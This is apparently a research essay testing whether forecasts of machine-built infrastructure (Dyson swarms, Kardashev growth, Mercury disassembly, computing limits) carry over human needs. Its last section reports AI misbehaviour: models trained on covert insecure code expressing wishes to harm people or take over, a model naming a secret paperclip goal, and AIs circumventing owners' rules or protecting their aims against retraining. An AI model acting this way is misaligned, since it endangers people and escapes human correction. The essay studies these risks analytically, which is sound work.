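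Others have given more practical reasons for machines to build in space. In an older forecast archived by Elon University, the writer Charles Platt pointed out that robots don't need air, don't mind weightlessness and could escape rules on pollution and safety by moving to the asteroids. The physicist Frank Tipler (2015) says in *AI's Will Save Us All* that no animal is adapted to life off the Earth but that AIs are. Bardi, in *The Limits to AIs*, expects humans and AIs to compete for land only until the AIs find better energy sources in space and a boundary forms between them, like the treeline between forest and grass.

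Much of this passes the substitution test. Air, gravity and mild weather keep people on Earth, and machines can do without all three. But Platt's factories would drop their finished goods back to Earth, presumably for human buyers, and escaping regulation is a reason to leave Earth only while someone enforces it.

The claim that most resources are in space also depends on the resource. Almost all sunlight is in space, but each square metre of the asteroid belt gets no more of it than a desert does on average, because the belt is so far from the Sun. The claim is less true of rock. The whole belt has only about 3% of the Moon's mass, while the Earth has about half the mass of the four rocky planets. In the early years, the most important resource is industry, and the mines, chip plants and power stations are all on Earth. To grow quickly, a machine economy would expand those first.

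That makes Bardi's "transient" competition less comforting. If energy use doubled every year, the machines would need only nine years to warm the planet by 6 °C with non-solar power, and they might well spend those years building the rockets. The economist Noah Smith treats separation as something people would have to bring about. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025), he suggests developing space faster so that humans and AIs have less to compete over. This seems a sounder use of the argument, since heat released in space doesn't warm the Earth, as long as the power is used there too.

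### The price of sparing Earth

Even machines that had moved into space might come back for the resources they left behind. Yudkowsky makes this argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 0.000000045% of the sky, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up only that share of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. The same share of the roughly $170 billion that the French billionaire Bernard Arnault had at the time is $77. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not spare the Earth this sunlight just because it had plenty, as Arnault would not send you $77 just because he is rich.

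People might not be able to buy the sunlight either. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but this result assumes that both sides go on existing with what they have. It doesn't show that a superintelligence would always have a reason to trade with us, or that people could do more with $77 worth of sunlight than a superintelligence could. Horses could still do some useful labour after the car arrived, but that labour was often worth less than their hay.

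Several readers objected to the comparison with Arnault. He has given large sums to charity, so a prediction that he would spare a little for somebody would have been right. One reader also said that humanity would be asking to keep something it already has, which is easier to grant than a gift. Another pointed to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks a superintelligence might care about people at least slightly. Yudkowsky answers that our survival would then depend entirely on that caring. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a tiny part of the sunlight that falls on the Earth, so an AI that wanted to keep us alive could do it even in a much smaller solar system.

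Yudkowsky is right that abundance alone would not protect the Earth, but abundance does affect how much an AI would have to care to spare it. A billionth of the AI's resources would cover the Earth's sunlight twice over. If the AI also wanted the planet's rock, a billionth would be far too little, because sparing the Earth would mean giving up half the material of the rocky planets. As one reader put it, an AI might care enough to spend a dollar on your survival but not enough to leave the Earth in one piece. An AI that cared a little might also move people somewhere that used fewer resources, or keep them only as software. A little kindness is therefore most likely to be enough when the AI has to give up only sunlight, and Yudkowsky's $77 understates what it would have to give up if its projects were larger.

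### Drift toward lethal conditions

The philosopher Forrest Landry and the AI safety writer Remmelt Ellen argue that even an AI that wanted to spare life would eventually destroy it. They call the process substrate-needs convergence, the substrate being the material a thing is made of. Ellen's essay *The Control Problem* describes a self-sufficient machine economy whose parts wear out and need replacing. The parts vary, and those that happen to affect their surroundings in ways that lead to more parts like them become more common, whatever the AI intended. Over time the surroundings come to suit machines, and Ellen thinks there is "mostly non-overlap" between what suits machines and what suits life. For instance, chipmakers melt silicon at over 1,400 °C and computers run best in the cold, while human bodies need something close to room temperature.

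*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sets out the theory in nine steps. The theory depends mostly on two of them: that machines and living things have incompatible physical needs, and that no AI, however intelligent, could control its own parts well enough to stop the drift.

The first of these is weak as stated. A furnace at 1,400 °C can stand in a town, because its walls keep the heat in. Ellen replies that temperature is a misleading example and that machines would need countless other conditions that are harder to control. Oxygen is perhaps the best candidate, since it corrodes metal and people need it. But removing the oxygen from the air by rusting iron would take a mass of iron about 1.5 million times the world's yearly steel production. Painting the steel or filling a building with nitrogen would be far cheaper. Ellen also says that hardware tolerates a much wider range of temperatures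 and pressures than bodies do, which implies that machines can work well in human conditions, as they do now.

Machines that work equally well at 15 °C and 25 °C have no need to heat the planet or to avoid heating it. The theory is more plausible here, because selection for growth would be enough to cause the heating. A population of machines that kept doubling would release dangerous amounts of heat even if none of them preferred a hotter world.

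Readers of the nine steps identified the claim about control as the crux. The essay says a proof is beyond its scope and offers comparisons instead, such as cancer cells that escape the body's immune system. One reader objected that small errors need not add up to failure, since people already run some systems with very low failure rates. Software can also check its copies against the original far better than a cell can. Forethought expects standard error-correcting codes to leave each AI chip in orbit with at most about one uncorrected memory error in ten years. This doesn't fully answer Ellen, who also includes changes that no code detects, such as those that machines learn or that come from new combinations of parts. But it shows that drift need not be fast, and nobody has shown that drift must overcome control. *Substrate Needs Convergence* nevertheless claims that a self-sufficient machine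 economy compatible with life is impossible in principle.

Landry's argument also applies to machines that have moved to space. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of Landry's dialogue *No People as Pets*, argues that any barrier between the machine world and the living one would have to be perfect forever. With enough machines and time, some would cross it. This worry is reasonable if nobody guards the barrier, but a guarded barrier could fail occasionally and recover, as quarantines do, as long as the guards remained stronger than whatever got through.

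### Whether machines would keep Earth cool

James Lovelock, who originated the Gaia theory that the Earth and its living things form one self-regulating system, reached almost the opposite conclusion. His 2019 book *Novacene* describes a coming age of artificial beings, which he calls cyborgs even though they contain no flesh. In an extract, *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (Lovelock, 2020), he says we need not fear them because "initially at least" they will need the living world to keep the Earth cool. In an interview with BBC Science Focus, *James Lovelock*, he adds that they would be obliged to help us keep it cool.

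The argument depends on machines being unable to live on a hot Earth. Lovelock, in *Gaia's Fever*, another extract from the book, sets the limit at an average of 47 °C, beyond which "even silicon-based intelligence would face an impossible environment". He bases this limit on the oceans rather than on chips, which throttle themselves only at around 83 °C. As the oceans warm, they release water vapour, which traps more heat, and Lovelock thought the process would end with steam so hot and dense that it dissolves rock. Balbi and Lingam place the start of serious water loss at 47 to 67 °C, so the lower end of their range matches his figure. Machines on the surface would have good reason to avoid such warming, but machines in orbit would not have this problem.

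Lovelock also assumes that only living things can do the cooling. Plants and sea creatures have removed huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, and machines would be foolish to destroy organisms that do this unaided while the machine economy is still young. The machines could eventually replace them with mirrors in space or reflective particles in the upper air. The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* notes that the cyborgs would probably adopt such methods anyway. Even if the climate depended on algae and forests, it would not depend on people. Lovelock himself thought cyborgs might keep humans as exhibits, as Kew Gardens keeps plants.

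The two limits are also far apart. Lovelock's limit is 32 degrees above the Earth's current average of about 15 °C. He would have wanted a wide safety margin, because an asteroid strike or a huge eruption could disable the planet's natural cooling, and he suspected that even 30 °C might be a tipping point. A cautious machine economy might therefore hold the average at 25 °C, 10 degrees above today's. Its computers would work well enough at that temperature, but studies cited by Balbi and Lingam suggest that 10 to 12 degrees of warming would cause heat stress in many species and make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for people.

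## Space expansion without settlers

Machines that needed more energy than the Earth can shed as heat would have to use it in space. Physicists and astronomers have described since the 1960s how a civilization might do this, but the early proposals mostly assumed that the builders were people, or something like people, who were running out of room. Without settlers, some of the reasons for going disappear, and most of the building material is no longer needed.

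### Room for a growing population

The physicist Freeman Dyson, in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), suggested that astronomers look for civilizations by the heat their industry gives off. He assumed that an intelligent species keeps growing until it runs into the limits of its supplies, as Thomas Malthus had argued about people. At 1% a year, population and industry would grow about a trillionfold in 3,000 years, which is very short compared with the life of a star. A species that had grown so much would need all its star's light. In a solar system like ours, it could take Jupiter apart and spread it around the Sun at twice the Earth's distance, in a shell two or three metres thick that could be made "comfortably habitable". (Dyson said he was not predicting this for our own system, only describing what might have happened in others.)

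Most writers now use "Dyson sphere" to mean a Dyson swarm, a very large number of collectors orbiting a star to capture much of its light, because a rigid shell could drift into the star.

Several details of Dyson's shell depend on it being inhabited. A solar collector can be thinner than paper, so only the inhabitants need the shell to be as thick as he proposed. They also need its distance from the Sun. At twice the Earth's distance, a shell that radiated all the Sun's heat would be about 4 °C, a temperature they could live in. Collectors without inhabitants could sit much closer to the Sun, where surrounding it would take far less material.

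The physicist Gerard O'Neill (1974), in *The Colonization of Space*, began with what people need to live normally: energy, air, water, land and gravity. He proposed pairs of cylinders, each about 4 miles across and 16 miles long, that would turn once every two minutes to imitate gravity. They would have air at sea-level pressure and soil 1.5 metres deep, and one drawing shows mountains copied from the Grand Teton range in Wyoming. O'Neill estimated that space had room for at least 20,000 times the population of his day, and that people would fill it in about 500 years if the population kept doubling every 35 years. In Davis (1979), *Interview Gerard K. O'Neill Space Colonies*, he described his motives as "largely humanistic".

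O'Neill's cylinders would weigh about 7.5 tonnes per square metre of surface, mostly because of the soil and the steel that holds everything in. Binder's plastic solar film weighs about 100 grams per square metre, so the mass of one square metre of cylinder would make 75,000 square metres of film. The comparison is rough, since Binder designed the film to last a year on the ground, but no likely correction would eliminate so large a difference. O'Neill thought machines would eventually do most of the construction, and the residents would work in fields such as architecture, forestry and landscaping. Without residents, little of his design remains except the mirrors, the power stations and the machines that build them.

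### A fixed rate of growth

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilizations by how much power they use. On the Kardashev scale, a Type I civilization uses about as much as humanity did then, a Type II civilization uses the output of its star, and a Type III civilization uses the output of its galaxy. Later writers usually define a Type I civilization as one that uses as much power as its planet receives in sunlight. Kardashev assumed that energy use would keep growing by 1% a year and said he saw no reason why it should slow down much.

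The time this takes is easy to calculate. Humanity used about 4 × 10¹² watts in 1964 and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶, which is 10¹⁴ times as much. Growth of 1% a year gets there in

ln(10¹⁴) / ln(1.01) = 32.2 / 0.00995 ≈ 3,240 years

which Kardashev rounded to 3,200. The result depends almost entirely on the growth rate. Gurovich (2026), in *Kardashev's Conundrum*, found that world energy use actually grew by about 2% a year between 1965 and 2024. But a straight line that adds the same 0.24 trillion watts every year fits those six decades equally well. The table shows how long each kind of growth would take to go from today's 20 trillion watts to the Sun's output.

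| Growth in energy use | Time to reach the Sun's output |
|---|---|
| 0.24 trillion watts added each year | 1.6 million billion years |
| 1% a year | 3,100 years |
| 2% a year | 1,500 years |
| Doubling every year | 44 years |

Gurovich concludes that no civilization is likely to use a whole star's output, because steady additions would take far longer than the age of the universe and limits such as waste heat would stop exponential growth first. This is reasonable for a civilization that stays on its planet and grows as ours has. It says little about machines that build more machines, since human populations and incomes shaped the figures for 1965 to 2024, and heat released in space does not warm the Earth. (Gurovich also proposes ranking civilizations by the energy they use per Bitcoin calculation, and it is hard to think of a more human unit.)

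Kardashev's date for using a whole galaxy, 5,800 years from 1964, is too early for any builder. It leaves 2,600 years to get from one star to all the others, but the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. A sphere of settled space can grow only as fast as its edge moves, so at a constant speed its volume increases with the cube of time. After 1,000 years of expansion, the volume takes another 260 years to double, and after 10,000 years it takes another 2,600. Exponential growth is therefore possible only while a civilization is still filling the space near home.

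### Scenarios built on human needs

To avoid relying on a single trend, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, described the world 1,000 years from now by choosing among options for eight features, such as whether resources are scarce, who rules, and where most technology is. These options allow 5,760 combinations. Claude drafted arguments for and against each pair of options, and the researchers decided which pairs could exist together. For instance, they rejected a single ruler in an egalitarian society. Removing inconsistent combinations and merging similar ones left ten scenarios. For each, the researchers worked out how people would meet needs such as food, protection and leisure, and what technology that would take.

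Energy use has stopped growing in five of the ten scenarios and swings between growth and collapse in another. It is still growing in the other four, but by no more than 0.35% a year in three of them. Growth comes close to Kardashev's 1% only in "Deus Ex Machina", in which conscious AI leaves the Earth to humans and rebuilds the rest of the solar system. That is also the only scenario with parts of a Dyson sphere. Haqq-Misra and colleagues warn that these counts are not probabilities, since nobody knows which scenarios are more likely.

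In a 2025 sequel subtitled *Luminosity and mass as limits to growth*, Haqq-Misra and colleagues point out that many uses of Kardashev's scale assume that energy use and territory grow together, which often doesn't happen in their scenarios.

| Scenario | Energy use compared with today | Territory | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land | 0.05 times | Earth | None |
| Golden Age | 1.3 times | Venus to Neptune | None |
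| Out of Eden | 3 times | Mercury to the edge of the solar system | None |
| Wild West | 13 times | Earth to the asteroid belt | 0.26% |
| Sword of Damocles | 33 times | Venus to the Kuiper belt, beyond Neptune | 0.35% |
| Deus Ex Machina | 17,000 times | Mercury to the edge of the solar system | 0.98% |

The energy figures also rest on a human-centred assumption. Haqq-Misra and colleagues multiply each scenario's population by 75 gigajoules a year, which is enough for a person today to live well. They do this even for the AI civilization, which they treat as 200 trillion individuals. The resulting total is only about a billionth of the Sun's output, although the scenario includes collectors that capture a large fraction of that output. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would pass this total in about 14 years. The researchers make a good case that a human future need not involve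 endless growth, but their figure for the AI civilization tells us little about how much energy AI would use.

Kopparapu, Kofman and colleagues (2024), in *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature*, use the same 75 gigajoules to estimate how much energy people could ever need. Today's solar panels could supply 10 billion people at that level by covering about 3% of the Earth's land, and 30 billion by covering about 9%. The Sun's full output would be enough for 20 trillion times the current population. Kopparapu and colleagues therefore doubt that a civilization would ever need a Dyson sphere, and suggest that this may be one reason astronomers haven't found any.

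A species with a stable population would not need a star's whole output to live well, which is a good answer to Dyson. But a stable population limits energy use only if the energy is for people. The AI in Bostrom's example, which is built to calculate pi, could always use more energy to compute more digits.

### Taking Mercury apart

In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg describe an expansion that needs no settlers. They wanted to show that a civilization able to use its star's energy could fairly easily reach other galaxies, which makes the absence of visitors more puzzling. The longer of their plan's two stages is building a Dyson swarm out of Mercury.

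In Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, robots start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power mines, refineries and electromagnetic launchers, which send material into orbit to be made into solar collectors. The collectors beam energy back to the planet, which speeds up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the captured sunlight arrives as useful power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, and that each load takes five years to turn into working collectors. On these assumptions, the robots take Mercury apart in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

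In the talk *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong assumes that half of Mercury's mass is usable. Spread around the Sun at Mercury's distance, it would form a layer about half a millimetre thick, which would be plenty for a swarm made mostly of huge mirrors. Armstrong calls taking a planet apart the conservative assumption, because better materials might make it unnecessary.

Energy would hardly slow the work. A square metre of iron half a millimetre thick weighs about 4 kilograms, and lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules. If only a tenth of the energy went into lifting, each square metre would take about 350 megajoules in total. A square metre of collector would deliver 3,000 watts, so it would collect that much energy in 32 hours. The five-year wait for processing is what limits the speed of the work. Over the whole project, the collecting area would double about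 every eight months on average, not far from Binder's estimates for factories on Earth.

The plan uses about 12,000 times less material than Dyson's shell because the collectors are thinner and closer to the Sun. It reduces the energy needed by an even larger factor. Dyson calculated that taking Jupiter apart would use 800 years of the Sun's output. Overcoming Mercury's gravity would use less than an hour and a half of that output.

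Heat is a weakness of the schedule. If the robots remove most of the planet in four years and only a tenth of the power goes into lifting, much of the rest will end up as heat at the mines. By the plan's own figures, this could exceed a billion watts per square metre of Mercury's surface, compared with about 63 million at the surface of the Sun. The robots could reduce the heat by refining the rock in orbit and using launchers that waste less energy, but the last stage would probably still take much longer than four years. The plan also assumes very good automation, a condition that Muehlhauser (2014) quotes in *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, and nobody has yet built a machine that can copy itself completely from raw rock.

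The other stage is to launch self-copying probes. Tsiolkovsky's equation shows that a rocket carrying all its own fuel would be enormously heavy. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore use launchers that stay behind, so that a probe needs fuel only to slow down. Faster probes can reach more galaxies, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away. *What are the claims arguments made in Eternity in Six Hours*, a LessWrong forum discussion, lists how many galaxies are within reach at three speeds. The last column shows how much mass per galaxy six hours of the Sun's output could launch if no energy were lost.

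| Speed of probes | Galaxies within reach | Mass per galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 116 million | 5,100 tonnes |
| 80% of light speed | 762 million | 180 tonnes |
| 99% of light speed | 4.13 billion | 3.7 tonnes |

None of these numbers depends on what the builders are like, but the plan does need a builder that wants something in other galaxies. Tipler argues in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) that almost any motive would lead a capable species to launch at least one self-copying probe, whether it wanted to meet others or study the stars.

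Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, replies that the motive for exploring other stars can run out. Bringing goods home would hardly be profitable, so the benefit would be the knowledge that probes sent back. After thousands of similar stars there might be little left to learn, while the builders would still have to worry that their probes could turn on them. The argument is fairly good for the builders Corbet describes, who are curious and have a home to report to, but an AI that wanted material could use it where it found it. The worry about rebellious probes applies better to an AI, because a copy that acquired different goals would be its rival too.

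### What a machine would use a star for

Launching the probes would take only six hours of sunlight, so it gives no reason to keep a Dyson swarm running for billions of years. Manufacturing is a better reason, but only while there is material left to work on. After that, the most plausible use is computing, because computers can always use more energy to calculate more digits, run more simulations or make more plans.

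Physics sets a minimum for the energy this takes. When a computer erases a bit, two possible states become one, and the computer's entropy, which measures how many arrangements its parts could be in, falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. If they gain it as heat at temperature T, the heat is at least

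E = kT ln 2

Landauer's limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961, is the minimum energy a computer must release as heat to erase one bit of information. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, it is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space, it is a hundredth of that, because a given amount of heat adds a hundred times as much entropy to surroundings that are a hundred times colder. Today's chips use thousands of times the minimum, so for now better chips would save far more energy than colder ones. A computer can also avoid much of this energy use by running in reversible steps that erase nothing, though it would still have to erase its errors.

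A refrigerator would not let a warm computer avoid the limit. Moving one joule of heat from 3 kelvin to 300 takes at least 99 joules of work, enough to cancel the saving. To keep the saving, the computer has to radiate its heat at 3 kelvin, where a square metre gives off less than five millionths of a watt, compared with about 460 watts at 300 kelvin. A shell radiating the Sun's whole output at 3 kelvin would need a radius of about a quarter of a light year. Using all of Jupiter to build it would provide about 0.02 grams of material per square metre.

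An AI would therefore have to choose between using a whole star quickly at a warm temperature and using a little of its energy very efficiently in the cold. If it wanted results soon, it would build something like a Dyson swarm. If it only wanted to do as many calculations as possible, however long they took, it might prefer large, dim computers far from any star. Forecasts of a bright swarm full of busy minds assume some impatience, which is natural in beings that live for decades.

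### Waiting for a colder universe

In 2017 Sandberg, Armstrong and the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggested that old civilizations might have gathered the resources they needed and gone dormant until the universe was colder, which would explain why nobody has seen them. Space cools as the universe expands, and after more than a trillion years it will be about 10³⁰ times colder than it is now. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, falls in proportion to temperature, so a joule saved until then could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits.

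Charles Bennett, a physicist known for work on reversible computing, replied in 2019 with the economist Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel. They pointed out that a computer can pass its entropy to anything still orderly instead of releasing it as heat into empty space. A blank memory, for example, can take in unwanted bits one for one. The universe already contains vast stores of usable order, and waiting does not enlarge them.

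The reply removes most of the reason to wait, and waiting has other drawbacks. Stars burn their fuel whether or not anybody uses the light, so a sleeping civilization would first have to put them out or take them apart. It would also have to guard its stores against anyone still awake. The proposal is still an interesting example of a plan that hardly any human would consider, but that an AI might if it did not prefer results now to results in a trillion years.

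### Sunlight or the Sun

Dyson and Kardashev treated a star as a source of light and asked how much of that light a civilization could capture. In their 2025 sequel, Haqq-Misra and colleagues call this maximum the "luminosity limit" and argue that a civilization could exceed it by using the star's matter. The Sun will fuse only about a tenth of its hydrogen before it swells into a red giant. An AI that removed the gas and fused it in reactors could get more than ten times as much energy as the Sun will radiate in the next five billion years, and could choose when to use it. Dropping the gas onto a neutron star or into a black hole could release ten times as much energy as fusing it.

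Lifting the gas out of the Sun's gravity would be slow because it would take as much energy as the Sun emits in tens of millions of years, though that is less than a thousandth of the energy in the fuel. A growing machine economy would therefore collect sunlight first, since it could build collectors in decades. A very impatient AI would never start lifting the gas, but one that valued all times equally would see a shining star as losing fuel that could be used later.

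People have proposed removing some of the Sun's gas to keep it from becoming a red giant and burning the Earth. Machines would not need that reason, because removing the gas would also give them a smaller star that burned its fuel more slowly.

The astronomical evidence for this kind of engineering is very weak. Clément Vidal, a philosopher who studies the search for alien technology, has suggested that some pairs of stars in which one draws gas from the other could be living or technological systems. He calls these systems "stellivores", but astronomers already explain such pairs by gravity alone.

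### Expanders and compact civilizations

AIs could fill space even if most of them might prefer to stay at home. Hanson made this argument in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Suppose colonies differ in how much of their wealth they spend on founding new colonies. Those that spend the most reach new stars first, and the colonies they found tend to do the same. After many generations, the colonies at the frontier spend nearly everything on founding new ones, even if few of the original settlers wanted this.

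The same thing can happen between civilizations. If 999 of 1,000 stay at home and one sends out self-copying probes, that one can fill the galaxy. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, calculate that a traveller moving at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed. Corbet admits that this is a weak point of the argument from boredom and fear, which requires every civilization to lose interest or meet enough others to make it stop.

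In his 2008 paper *Against the Empire*, Ćirković argued that the picture of a civilization spreading over the galaxy came from the history of human empires, and perhaps from biological instincts that an advanced civilization would have left behind. Such a civilization might be more like a city-state, compact and very efficient. By staying small, it would avoid long communication delays and keep control over all its parts. It could improve its life by making better use of what it had rather than expanding.

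Delays matter a great deal to fast machines that have to work together, but many goals don't require cooperation. Copies of an AI that makes paperclips could work around separate stars for ever without exchanging a message. Extra resources also remain useful to an efficient AI. If it learns to do a hundred times as much with each joule, having a hundred times as many joules would still let it do a hundred times more. Ćirković's argument works best for an AI with limited wants, or for one that fears losing control of distant copies more than it values what they could gather.

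Hanson's argument has a gap too, because it depends on colonies differing and passing on their differences. Human colonies would do this, since founders can't control what their descendants will want. Software can copy itself exactly and check the copies. If the first AI to leave the solar system kept the same goal in all its probes, selection would have no differences to act on, and whether the probes kept expanding would depend on that goal. The selection argument is therefore most convincing where many independent AIs exist, or where copies gradually change and nobody corrects the changes.

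### What searches have found

Dyson's proposal was valuable because astronomers could test it. A swarm has to radiate the energy it uses as heat, so a star inside one would look dim in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared.

A search for Dyson spheres in data from the IRAS satellite could have detected a complete sphere around a Sun-like star up to about 1,000 light years away. That volume contains about a million such stars, and the search found only a few candidates, all ambiguous. In 2024 a team led by Matías Suazo searched data on five million stars and picked out seven with more infrared light than expected. Other astronomers soon found radio sources very close to three of the seven, and these sources are probably dusty background galaxies. According to Gurovich, no search has yet confirmed a Dyson sphere. A survey of about 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilization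 appeared to be turning more than 85% of the starlight into heat.

These results imply that complete Dyson spheres are very rare in our neighbourhood, at most a few per million Sun-like stars. They are much weaker evidence against partial swarms, which would block only a little of a star's light, or against cold computers, which would radiate at wavelengths these surveys did not cover.

Old swarms may also have disappeared. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) describes calculations by the astronomer Brian Lacki, who found that a swarm without maintenance soon destroys itself. Once the collectors drift out of their planned orbits, each can expect a collision after roughly one orbital period divided by the fraction of the star that the swarm covers. For a swarm covering 1% of the Sun at the Earth's distance, that is about a century. Each high-speed crash throws out fragments that cause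 more crashes, until only dust is left. In our solar system, Jupiter's gravity would disrupt even a carefully arranged swarm within several hundred thousand years, a short time by astronomical standards. Working robots could prevent this by steering the collectors and recycling the debris, so the searches are better evidence about maintained swarms than about abandoned ones.

The empty sky does not show that advanced AI does not expand, because the searches limit only the number of civilizations multiplied by the share of them that build visible structures. The sky would look the same if every AI expanded but no other civilization had ever existed nearby. The idea that AIs usually destroy their makers would not explain the empty sky, since an AI that did so and then built a swarm would be just as visible.

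An AI that left its makers alone could be harder to notice. In the Deus Ex Machina scenario, humans live on an Earth without pollution, and Haqq-Misra and colleagues calculate that its atmosphere would look the same from a distance as it did before farming began. Astronomers who found such a planet would probably announce the discovery of life and see no sign of the machines on neighbouring planets.

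## How human influence could shape what AI builds

An AI that left a clean Earth to its human inhabitants, as in the Deus Ex Machina scenario, would need a reason to spare them. The most likely reason is that people had given it orders or shaped its aims. The strongest case for human-centred forecasts also starts from human influence, since people will own the first machines, write the text they learn from, and supply the factories they start in. If one of these influences explains a human feature in a forecast, the feature passes the substitution test, but only while the influence lasts.

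### Human owners

As long as people direct the machines, much of what the machines build will be for people. Binder points out that machines that build drones can also build houses and hospitals, and don't have to be used for weapons rather than household goods. The early boom might bring more people into factories, because rising prices would make it worth running idle plants again. Those plants would need canteens and toilets, so it is probably correct to include them in forecasts of the first few years.

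People who order a project usually specify its purpose but leave the method open. A hospital needs beds that fit a human body, doors wide enough for the beds, and air that patients can breathe. A forecaster can't infer from these requirements how the machines would make the steel, or whether the truck that delivered it would have a cab. Human features are safest to assume in the things people use, and the assumption needs more checking further back in the supply chain.

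The share of construction that serves people could shrink even if people stayed in charge. Binder estimates that giving everyone a wealthy American's standard of living would take more than ten times today's output. If the economy doubled every year, it would be a thousand times today's size in ten years, and even fifty times today's output would be only 5% of it. How the other 95% was used would depend on what else the owners wanted.

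The owners might also be few. Binder argues that governments have had to answer to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. A state with automated factories and weapons would need neither, much as rulers funded by oil can already ignore their people. It would still build what humans wanted, but that could be only what a few of them wanted, such as palaces and drones. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival, so a small group in one country might decide most of what the world's machines built.

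Human direction would end if AIs stopped obeying, but Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that even AIs with strange drives might keep following instructions. To do so, they would mainly have to refuse certain actions, such as resisting shutdown, which they could do without sharing their owners' idea of a good future. An AI that ruled the world, by contrast, would need almost perfect values, because it would pursue any flaw in them to an extreme. Carlsmith compares AIs that take orders to image-recognition programs, which make mistakes no person would make but are still reliable enough to use.

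Unlike an image program, an AI with long-term goals might look for ways around its owner's rules. Carlsmith concedes that such an AI might find a harmful plan that its prohibitions happened not to cover, and he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on such refusals in AIs smarter than people. Humans could keep directing what AI builds for as long as the refusals held, but nobody yet knows how long that would be.

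### Aims learned from human text

Machines that had picked up human aims might also build things for human reasons without being told to. Developers train a language model to predict the next bit of text in a huge collection of human writing, then train it further to act as a helpful assistant. Researchers disagree about what aims this training produces.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training produces preferences unlike the ones the trainers intended. Their main comparison is with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that human writing makes human ideas more prominent in an AI's thinking, but say that "this doesn't help much". They compare this to monkeys at typewriters, which are far more likely to produce one act of *Hamlet* with a few typos than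 the complete works of Shakespeare, but have no realistic chance of either. They say an AI might end up with a drive distantly related to kindness, but that caring about people in the right way is "a narrow target".

Human influence could lead an AI to build things that look human but are no use to any human. In the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, for instance, an AI breeds human-like creatures to approve of its work.

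The comparison with evolution is loose. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that training is more like breeding animals, because developers choose the text a model learns from. This makes training more controlled than evolution was, though breeding can also have unintended results, such as sheepdogs that sometimes herd children. Carlsmith adds that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made them want it directly, whereas language models learn early what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean. This makes human-like aims more likely but doesn't guarantee them, because an AI can understand an idea without caring about it. Quintin Pope goes further in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, and expects the minds of AIs that learn from human writing to be close to ours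 and to cover only a small part of the range of possible minds.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a more detailed account of how human traits might carry over. To continue a story about a man competing with a friend for a job, a model has to predict what the man would do. It therefore learns to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the Assistant is made from human material and should have recognizably human traits, including bad ones such as ambition and resentment.

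When researchers trained models to write code with hidden security flaws, the models also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways, so the training moved the Assistant towards a malicious character. The models did not develop this wider malice when the training requests openly asked for insecure code. Models also sometimes describe themselves with human details that make no sense for an AI. A Claude model that ran a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blazer and a red tie.

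Stories about AI in the training text may also influence what an AI does. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about not revealing its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that training had rewarded such a goal, and suspect that it came from stories about AI takeover. They also cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the training text made the resulting assistant behave worse, while descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. Forecasts could help to fulfil themselves in this way. An AI trained on texts about AIs building Dyson swarms might build one in imitation, whether or not it needed the energy.

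Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Can't we just train it to act like a human?* that an AI that imitates a drunk person doesn't become drunk. That is true, but a program imitating a drunk driver at the wheel of a real truck would still crash it. What an AI would build depends on whether the imitation would continue in situations that no human has written about, such as running a whole planet's industry. Marks and colleagues, who work on Claude at Anthropic, are unsure how complete their account is and whether the underlying model might have aims apart from those of the character it plays.

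Learned aims could last a very short or a very long time. Another round of training can change them, as training on insecure code did, and an AI that learned mostly from its own results might drift away from human ideas altogether. But an AI that could protect its aims might keep them long after there was no one left to give it orders.

### Preferences in today's models

Researchers have begun to measure what language models prefer, in the limited sense of what they reliably choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, drew up 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them, and presented each pair in both orders. They then gave every outcome a score, called its utility, in the form of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance that a model chooses x over y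 is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

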